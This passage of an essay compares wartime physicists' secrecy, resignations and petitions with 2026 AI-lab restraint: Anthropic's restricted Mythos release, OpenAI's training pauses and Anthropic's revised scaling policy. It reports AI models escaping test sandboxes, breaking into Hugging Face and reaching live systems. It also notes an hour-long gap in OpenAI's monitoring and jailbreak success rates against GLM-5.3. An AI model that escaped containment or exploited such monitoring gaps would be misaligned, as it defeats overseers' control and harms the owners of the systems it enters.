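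The labs seem to have pulled back from publishing mostly for commercial reasons. Safety was a respectable second reason, and the concern may well have been sincere, but they would probably have stopped publishing without it. Gregory Breit's committee of 1940 meant to print its withheld papers eventually, whereas OpenAI made no comparable promise about GPT-4. Such secrecy also makes it harder for outside scientists to check a lab's claims about the safety of its models.

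### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Dario Amodei and Clark both worked on GPT-2 and later helped found Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The company was concerned about the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities (mistakes in software that an attacker can use) and writing exploits (programs that use those mistakes).

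Anthropic had concrete evidence that its model could be misused. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious vulnerabilities the model found that were unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a common video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. The model found nearly all of the vulnerabilities without human guidance, and maintainers had fixed those in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux by the time of the announcement.

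No law required the decision, and Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it must take as its models improve, did not either. In the document describing the model's tests, Anthropic attributed the decision to the large jump in capabilities. It expected other developers, including some who might be less careful, to reach the same level soon, and it wanted defenders to have the tool first.

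Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, which competes with Anthropic in AI. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, so they could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Anthropic also promised a public report within 90 days.

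Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes for many flaws that still needed fixing. A hash is a short code computed from a document that nobody can use to recover the text. Once the text is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the author had written the text earlier. Victor Weisskopf's 1939 plan would likewise have secured credit for a discovery before anyone could read about it.

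Simon Willison, an independent software developer without access to the model, thought the arrangement reasonable because the risks were credible and giving trusted teams extra time was worth the inconvenience. Others doubted that the model was so special. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, and a security firm, Aisle, said its own system was beating Mythos on several tests. That weakens the case for withholding the model but doesn't remove it, because an attacker who can find bugs with expert help still gains a lot from a cheap tool that needs none.

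### Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, two months after the first announcement, Anthropic released a version to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a single model in two configurations. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that passed risky questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Anthropic made Fable's safeguards cautious, so they sometimes caught harmless requests, but they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

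Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) drew attention to how quickly Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. Commercial pressure probably played a part. But the release was not a change of policy, because Anthropic had said in April that it wanted everyone to be able to use models of this class once it had better safeguards.

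The arrangement has lasted, apart from an interruption in June, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models for a time. In October the company opened its security programme to more applicants, with three tiers of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, announces one underlying model, again offered in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations doing security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that by default the company keeps these organisations' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. The same default applies to Fable users.

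Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so approved users pay no premium. The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly outside the risky fields. On one test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. In most of Anthropic's applications, Opus 4.8 answers the questions that Fable's cybersecurity safeguards flag, and Opus 5 answers those that Fable's biology safeguards flag, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

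This restraint differs from OpenAI's with GPT-2, when the company kept the dangerous version on its own computers until November 2019. With Fable, anyone can send requests to the capable model, and protection depends on the filters around it. If someone found a reliable way past them, the public would in effect have Mythos. But Anthropic has not published the weights of either model, so it can tighten the filters or cut off a user at any time, whereas OpenAI could not take GPT-2 back once people had downloaded it.

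### When publication helps defenders

Security researchers have long debated whether to publish software vulnerabilities, and many favour publishing them after giving the software's maker time to prepare a fix. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply adopting that conclusion. They proposed comparing how much a publication helps people who would do harm with how much it helps those trying to prevent it.

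How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether it brings more people to work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how easily that solution can reach everyone who needs it. Software flaws often have good solutions that are easy to distribute, because a programmer can correct a mistake and send the correction to millions of machines. Much misuse of AI exploits people or institutions, which cannot be fixed this way. For example, nobody can send readers an update that makes them immune to convincing fake text.

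By this reasoning GPT-2 was the harder case in principle, even though it did less harm than OpenAI feared. Mythos finds flaws that programmers can fix, so a good defence exists. Releasing the model to everyone at once would still have let attackers start searching at the same time as defenders. Restricted access lets defenders start first, which matters because an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

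Even publishing a fix can help attackers if users have not yet installed it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. The model analyzed fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. It identified what each one repaired and built working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Visiting a web page was enough to expose a victim's files and passwords. Defenders who use a head start to find flaws therefore also need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it.

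Z.ai has a fair argument against restricting access. As Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, it said that small security teams and open-source programmers also need these tools, and that a few companies with closed models should not control them. Volunteers maintain much of the software everyone relies on, and Anthropic's first partners were mostly very large organisations. Anthropic later widened access, which partly answers the objection.

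### How long the head start lasts

Restricted access keeps a capability from the public only until somebody else releases a similar model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that delay for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It takes an open model's score on a combined index of tests and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

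The gap in cybersecurity is wider. In October, Barry put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind the estimate in *The Epoch Brief* and warn that some come from only a few tests. GLM-5.3, the best open model, scored 160, which is between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and below Mythos Preview (165). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so the lag at release was probably closer to five months, which is the more useful figure for judging how long a head start lasts.

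The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got similar results. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that earlier open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The leading open model in June 2026 was GLM-5.2. Its cyber skills matched those of Anthropic's February model, Opus 4.6, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Mythos Preview was well ahead of Opus 4.6, so Uren (2026) was premature in concluding that month, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open models had made withholding pointless.

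By September the argument was much stronger. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. In their tests, simple tricks defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never defeated Claude's. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but Epoch's scores support the point that the gap had nearly closed.

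About five months is enough time for useful work. The Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, although finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it. A developer can also use the time to build better safeguards, as Anthropic did before releasing Fable, and to brief governments. Five months is far too short to replace old systems that nobody maintains, and usually too short to pass and enforce a new law. Anthropic thought defending the world's software might take years.

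Repairs can also fall behind the discovery of vulnerabilities. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described a flood of critical vulnerabilities in October that strained the people responding to them. He took their extra effort as a sign that the system was working, but expected the flood to take a long time to level off.

### How this differs from 1939

Rivals cannot simply measure a model's weights, as physicists could measure the neutron count in 1939, because the weights are made rather than found in nature. Other researchers can still work out the ideas behind a model for themselves, and announcing what it can do shows them that the goal is reachable. Fermi and Szilard could have lost their secret within days, while Anthropic's rivals needed months to catch up.

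This also changes how many groups have to agree. Joliot's refusal ended the 1939 plan because his team already had the result. In April, Anthropic could gain time without anyone else's agreement because no open model was yet as good, but it could not decide how much time. Suppose each rival i needs Tᵢ months to build a comparable model and then holds it back for hᵢ months. The capability becomes public after the smallest value of Tᵢ + hᵢ months. If three rivals need 5, 6 and 9 months and none holds back, it becomes public after 5. Persuading the fastest rival never to release would gain only one month.

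In August, Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners early access, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restraint with the standing restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both require organisations to register to use their strongest models for security work. A Chinese competitor has therefore also adopted the principle of waiting before release, but the companies do not agree on how long to wait.

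AI labs have one advantage that the physicists lacked. Once Joliot had published his neutron count, that secret could no longer be protected. AI models keep improving, so a lab that restricts access to each new one can keep defenders several months ahead of the public for as long as its lead lasts.

The incentives differ too. A physicist who withheld a paper risked losing credit for the discovery. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos, at least for two months, and bore the cost of the free credits it gave out. But it gained publicity and close relations with some of the world's largest companies, which could become paying customers. The company, rather than its individual scientists, makes these decisions, and it has investors to satisfy. Its stated reasons may still be true, and its sharing of the model with Google is some evidence that they were sincere. But a physicist's silence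 in 1940 was better evidence of fear, because he had almost nothing to gain from it.

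## Stopping work: resignations, moratoria and laboratory pauses

Scientists can also withhold their labour instead of their results. One person can resign from a project, usually for good, while everyone else carries on. A laboratory can pause, with its managers halting some of the work, keeping the staff and deciding when to restart. A whole field can observe a moratorium, an agreed stop to a kind of research for a set time or until set conditions are met. A resignation needs nobody's consent but removes only one worker, while a moratorium can stop the research only if nearly every group able to do it takes part. All three go further than withholding a finished model. Anthropic, for example, kept training new models while it restricted Mythos.

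### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, detected neutrons from fission in early 1939, saw that a bomb might follow, and agonised for months over whether to work on one, as he told the historian Martin Sherwin in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. That August he asked his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, for advice. Wertenstein found no mistake in his calculations, said he would not do such work himself, and left the decision to Rotblat's conscience. Rotblat decided to go ahead after Germany conquered Poland, reasoning that if Hitler got a bomb, only the threat of another bomb would deter him from using it. He took his plan to James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, in Liverpool, and followed him to Los Alamos in January 1944.

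Rotblat's reason for being there soon weakened. *Rotblat Account* describes a dinner at Chadwick's house in March 1944 at which General Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then tying down the German army. Rotblat wrote this from memory four decades later, but it fits Groves's testimony at Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start and had run the project on that basis. Niels Bohr also talked to Rotblat about a coming arms race between East and West. The huge scale of the American effort convinced Rotblat that Germany could not be matching it in the middle of a war.

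In October 1944 Chadwick, who saw high-level intelligence, told Rotblat that the Germans were not working on a bomb. The date surprised Sherwin, because direct evidence came only later, from Alsos, an Allied mission that searched for German atomic research. Rotblat was sure of the date, and said the news made him decide to ask to leave.

Rotblat needed the security officers to release him. They showed Chadwick a thick file alleging that Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Agents had followed him for months. He had been visiting a young woman in Santa Fe to help her through some trouble. Chadwick had given him permission, but the visits broke the security rules. The agents had reported conversations that never happened and given dates for them, so Rotblat could easily refute them. The intelligence chief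 admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was also true.

Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box of his research notes and letters had disappeared on the train from Washington to New York, and he never got it back. He later moved into medical physics and campaigned against nuclear weapons for the rest of his life, but he said little about his departure until an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* pressed him to write *Leaving the bomb project* (1985).

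### Why almost nobody followed

In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds after it became clear that Germany would not get the bomb. A few others, such as Lise Meitner, had refused to join. Refusing was probably easier than leaving, since they had no half-finished experiment and no colleagues on the project depending on them.

Rotblat asked his colleagues why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the calculations would prove right, and planned to wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb. But the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, three weeks after the test on 16 July. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and put off the question until peacetime. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for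 their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority and that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work. He had no way of counting them, and that judgement may be too harsh.

Two well-known colleagues later gave a simpler explanation, that they had not thought about leaving. Richard Feynman told the BBC in 1981 that he had joined because of Germany but that it never occurred to him to reconsider when Germany lost, which he called immoral. Robert Wilson, who headed a research division at Los Alamos, said in the 1980 film *The Day After Trinity* that he could not understand why he had not walked away, and that the idea was not in the air. Wilson had at least organised a meeting on the bomb's consequences. He recalled Oppenheimer arguing there that the countries founding the United Nations ought to know such a weapon existed, which gave worried scientists a reason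 to finish it.

Secrecy also mattered, because Rotblat heard about Germany through Chadwick and most of his colleagues had no such source. By the time Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, the test was only ten weeks away. Security officers had also forbidden Rotblat to explain himself, so his colleagues threw him a farewell party without knowing why he was leaving and had no chance to consider his reasons.

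### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon was able to explain publicly why he was leaving. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was quitting the AI industry, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities, and that it would be able to improve itself.

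According to Stanciuc, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but did not call it fake. He said that researchers see the dangers clearly and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. According to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because he thought Anthropic was more cautious. He still considered its efforts genuine, but had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

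Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, a personal judgement rather than a calculation. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence behave as intended, though he thought the risk from current models was low. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had already signed the employees' July letter asking Washington to support a coordinated slowdown, which is close to what Coxon wanted.

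Anthropic did not stop despite this agreement. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and two months later it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Its leaders could agree with Coxon about the danger and still keep working because they thought stopping alone would make things worse. Rotblat left when the reason for his work had disappeared. Anthropic's fear that a less careful rival would win was as strong as ever when Coxon left, but he no longer thought it was a good enough reason to do the work.

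Earlier resignations over safety had often moved people from one lab to another, so the field as a whole lost no labour. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI a few weeks earlier because he had lost confidence in it, did not join a rival.

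### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. On 7 August, the company determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

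OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and a program rewards success. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to collect evidence that the models behaved as intended. Many other jobs involving Astra stayed stopped until OpenAI could move them to better isolated computers, starting with safety research. Smaller-scale training continued throughout.

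OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring, which is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. A model could therefore misbehave for about an hour before anyone stopped it. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra delay might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. Anthropic did not slow down, and said in August that it did not need to, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, after staff accidentally gave them internet access, and it had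 paused some evaluations that summer.

OpenAI's next pause was shorter but broader. On 20 September a model in training, which was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and after testers had attacked the system further.

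Training resumed on 1 October, with no access to the live internet. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Their findings suggest that the repairs were incomplete, and they are a useful check because OpenAI had set the conditions for resuming and judged for itself that it had met them.

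Both pauses delayed OpenAI in a close race, so they were more than publicity. But they resemble a factory stopping a production line to repair it. The company asked whether it could contain its models during training, not whether it should build more capable ones. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed shared safety standards that would bind rivals too, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises their reasoning that pausing set OpenAI back competitively and that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground.

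### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the development and deployment of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without the promise to pause.

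Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. Larger studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

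The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress toward them. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the policy's designers had never counted on a voluntary pause and had suggested escape clauses for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. He feared that if Anthropic paused alone while the evidence was ambiguous, people would think it was crying wolf. He also thought that rigid thresholds distorted the company's assessments of its own models. He did not rule out that a lone pause might someday be the best way to sound an alarm, but did not want to commit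 to one in advance.

Some readers who replied to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change a broken promise. One recalled Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, so he is correct that it never gave an unconditional guarantee. But the critics have the stronger argument about the purpose of a commitment. A promise to stop matters most when it is hard to keep, and that difficulty was part of the reason Anthropic withdrew this one.

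Anthropic still favours pausing AI development if everyone does. In June, four months after dropping its own pledge, the company called for a global pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### The moratorium that held

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They were worried about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Berg had already shelved one of his own experiments. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions that grew stricter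 with the estimated risk. They kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the American research, issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. The hazards later turned out to be much smaller than feared, so the episode is better evidence that scientists can agree to pause research than that the pause prevented a disaster.

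The biologists wanted only to delay a short list of experiments until a conference a few months away, and everyone could do other work in the meantime. Researchers published openly and knew one another, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have had trouble using the results. Few companies had money at stake, and no government was racing a rival for the technology. The biologists also had a plausible way to resume safely, using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

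The physicists of 1945 lacked nearly all of these conditions. The Army controlled their work and forbade them to discuss it freely, so they could hardly agree to stop, and they could not expect the Army to accept a stop during a war. Nor could they postpone only the dangerous experiments, because the whole project existed to make the bomb. Competition, however, was largely no longer an obstacle. Germany was beaten and no other country was close to a bomb, so the fear of a rival, which had helped defeat Szilard's plan in 1939, was no longer a good reason to hurry.

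AI researchers have nearly the opposite problem. They can talk to each other and to the public, but they work for competing companies with enormous sums at stake, in countries that also compete. No single funder can make them all comply, and outsiders cannot easily see what a lab is training. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause, no major lab stopped. But OpenAI's September pause shows that a lab can define which work to halt and what must happen before it restarts, and several labs could in principle adopt the same terms. They would find it harder to agree on when a more capable model is safe enough to train, since Anthropic's tests often could not determine whether an existing model was dangerous.

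### "Someone less careful would take my place"

Many people who stay on dangerous projects, and companies that stay in the race, rely on some version of this argument:

1. The work will go ahead at much the same pace without me.
2. Whoever replaces or overtakes me will be less careful.
3. My care makes the outcome safer.
4. Leaving would do less good than staying.

The work will often go ahead without any one individual. The bomb test took place less than seven months after Rotblat sailed, and nothing suggests that his absence delayed it. But a thousand departures might make a difference even if each researcher is right that leaving alone would not. A reason for staying can also stop being true. In 1942 a physicist could reasonably fear that Germany would build a bomb if he did not. By late 1944 that fear was unfounded, but most of those who had relied on it to justify their work kept working.

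A researcher who resigns may be replaced by someone just as careful, since the company hires from the same pool of people. But if worried researchers keep leaving, the remaining staff will be less worried on average, which is a good reason for some of them to stay. The claim that someone less careful would take over is weaker when companies make it about each other, because at most one of them can be the most careful. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, reported Coxon's complaint that Anthropic was racing because it believed itself the only responsible lab.

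Careful people also need enough influence to change what happens. As an example of such influence, Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with pushing the company to build much stronger defences against people who try to trick its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The Los Alamos scientists who meant to speak up after the test had much less influence over how the government used their work.

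Even a careful lab may add to the danger by making the race faster. Suppose the risk of disaster is c if a careless lab builds the technology first and s if a careful lab does. If the careful lab competes, it has a chance q of coming first, but its presence speeds up the race and adds d to the risk. Competing then lowers the total risk only if q(c − s) is greater than d. If c is 20%, s is 10% and q is one half, competing helps as long as the faster race adds less than 5 percentage points. Nobody knows the real values. A lab that wants to compete anyway can easily choose values that favour competing, so outsiders have reason to be suspicious when its calculation supports that choice.

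The good a resignation does depends heavily on whether the person can speak publicly. Rotblat's resignation could not persuade anyone while he had to hide his reasons. Coxon reached a vast audience, although later resignations of this kind would probably get less attention. People who stay can also speak out, and Hubinger's agreement carried weight partly because he still worked at Anthropic.

The philosopher Bernard Williams objected in 1973 to judging such a choice by its consequences alone. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought that adding up the outcomes overlooked the fact that George would be acting against convictions that make him who he is. Wertenstein may have felt something similar in 1939 when he said that he would not work on a bomb.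 Rotblat did weigh the consequences. He joined the bomb project because of what Germany might do, and he left for the same reason once that danger had passed.

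## The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

Scientists who stayed on the bomb project could still object to how the government meant to use the bomb, and in the summer of 1945 some at the Met Lab did. James Franck's committee sent expert advice up the chain of command. Such advice draws its authority from its writers' knowledge, and it can succeed even if only one official reads it. Leo Szilard then organised a petition whose signers appealed to the President as a group and claimed a moral right to be heard because they had helped to make the bomb. Secrecy hurts a petition more than expert advice because a petition needs many signers. Szilard could not recruit people who did not know what they were building, and nobody outside the project could learn how many had signed.

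### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

Expert advice had worked in 1939. Szilard drafted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, which is dated 2 August of that year. *Materials Documenting Birth of Nuclear Age to Be Digitized* (Davies, 2014) mentions draft pages among Szilard's papers.

Einstein wrote that work by Joliot, Fermi and Szilard had made a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium likely in the near future, and that it might lead to extremely powerful bombs. He imagined a bomb too heavy for an aeroplane that a boat could carry into a port, where it would destroy the port. He asked Roosevelt to appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, look after the supply of uranium ore and help find money for experiments. He ended by warning that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

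Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered the letter from Einstein to him on 11 October, which led to the Uranium Committee and its $6,000 in funding. The request was easy to grant because it cost little, needed no other country's consent and offered the government a possible weapon, or at least some protection against a German one. In 1945 the scientists were asking the same government to give up an advantage that had cost about $2 billion. Einstein's letter achieved less than its fame suggests, since the full-scale effort began only after the British findings of 1941.

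### The Byrnes meeting

By the spring of 1945 Szilard wanted to warn Roosevelt again, this time about an arms race with the Soviet Union. Einstein wrote him a letter of introduction in March, but Roosevelt died on 12 April, before Szilard could see him. President Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who held no office but would soon become Secretary of State. On 28 May Szilard visited Byrnes at home in Spartanburg, South Carolina, with the chemist Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, an assistant director of the Met Lab. Szilard brought a memorandum of his arguments, but Byrnes flatly refused to share it with Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

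Most of what historians know about the conversation comes from Szilard's later recollections. He said Byrnes thought that Congress would want results for its money, and that showing off the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with in Eastern Europe. Szilard expected it to make the Soviet Union build its own bomb. Byrnes wrote in his memoirs that Szilard's manner and his wish to help make policy had made a bad impression on him.

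The failure mattered because Byrnes was Truman's personal representative on the Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy under Secretary of War Henry Stimson. The committee met three days later, on 31 May, with its Scientific Panel of Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), it concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a target of military significance. Compton briefed the Met Lab the next day. Franck's committee wrote its report over the following nine days, so it was arguing against a conclusion the Interim Committee had already reached.

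### The argument of the Franck Report

Franck's committee had seven members, including Szilard, the chemist Glenn Seaborg and Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted its report. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) first considered two ways the United States might protect itself without a treaty. It could keep its discoveries secret, or it could build bombs so fast that nobody would dare to attack.

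The Franck Report predicted that secrecy would fail within a few years. British scientists already knew nearly everything except some of the engineering, and French scientists would catch up quickly. Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps. After the war, the project's own scientists would disperse to universities and continue related research. The report also argued that the United States could not monopolize the world's uranium. The Soviet Union covered a fifth of the Earth's land, and it would be rash to assume that it had no large deposits.

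The committee also estimated that once the United States had revealed the bomb, other countries might need three or four years to overcome its existing head start, and eight or ten to draw level if the Americans kept working hard. The committee believed that having more bombs would not keep the United States safe, because nuclear war strongly favoured whoever struck first. An enemy could hide bombs in American cities and set them off together, and one that feared falling behind would be tempted to do so early. The only defence the committee could think of was to scatter industry and the people of big cities across the country, until no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking.

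The Franck committee much preferred an international agreement. Inspectors could ration uranium ore, or allow unlimited production and track every pound. The committee believed that other countries feared nuclear war as much as the United States did, so only a lack of mutual trust stood in the way. Its advice about Japan depended on this premise. A country that had secretly built such a weapon and used it without warning would struggle to convince others that it wanted the weapon abolished. The committee therefore proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use."

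Franck and his colleagues would have accepted bombing Japan after a demonstration if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps with an ultimatum first telling Japan to surrender or evacuate a region. If international control seemed unlikely, they thought even a harmless demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race at once. The United States would gain from a delay, since in five or six years it could expect to have a large stockpile, made by turning common uranium and thorium into bomb material. They admitted that without a demonstration the public might not support further work, and that leaks might start the race anyway. But they saw no good case for a surprise attack, whether or not control was likely.

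Most later readers saw an edited version of the report. Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify it in January 1946, and the Army required changes before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it that May. Wellerstein (2012) found in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that the censors had cut purely political passages. In 2014 he deciphered one sentence that they had crossed out in ink and typed over. It expressed the fear that surprise use of the bomb "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany", though he was not certain of the word "nascent".

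The edited text also makes the scientists' technical forecasts look better than they were. In June 1945 they expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years, but the first test reached that power five weeks later. FAS's *The "Franck Report"* (1945) reproduces a version in which somebody had changed the sentence to describe bombs "at present".

### The Scientific Panel and the Interim Committee

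Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides told him, untruthfully, that Stimson was away, so Franck gave it to an assistant. Compton attached a note criticising the report for ignoring the lives the bomb would probably save. He added that unless the bomb was used in the war, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would be like. Nobody knows whether Stimson saw the report. Rabinowitch later recalled feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists.

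Compton oversaw the Met Lab and also sat on the Scientific Panel, so he was forwarding advice that he opposed. The Chicago scientists had accepted the Panel as their channel but wanted to widen it. On 11 June nineteen of them, including Franck and Szilard, signed a letter to Stimson, which survives in the Szilard papers at the UC San Diego Library. They welcomed the four members but expressed concern that Urey was not on the Panel, citing his work on separating isotopes. They may also have wanted an ally, since Urey had gone with Szilard to see Byrnes.

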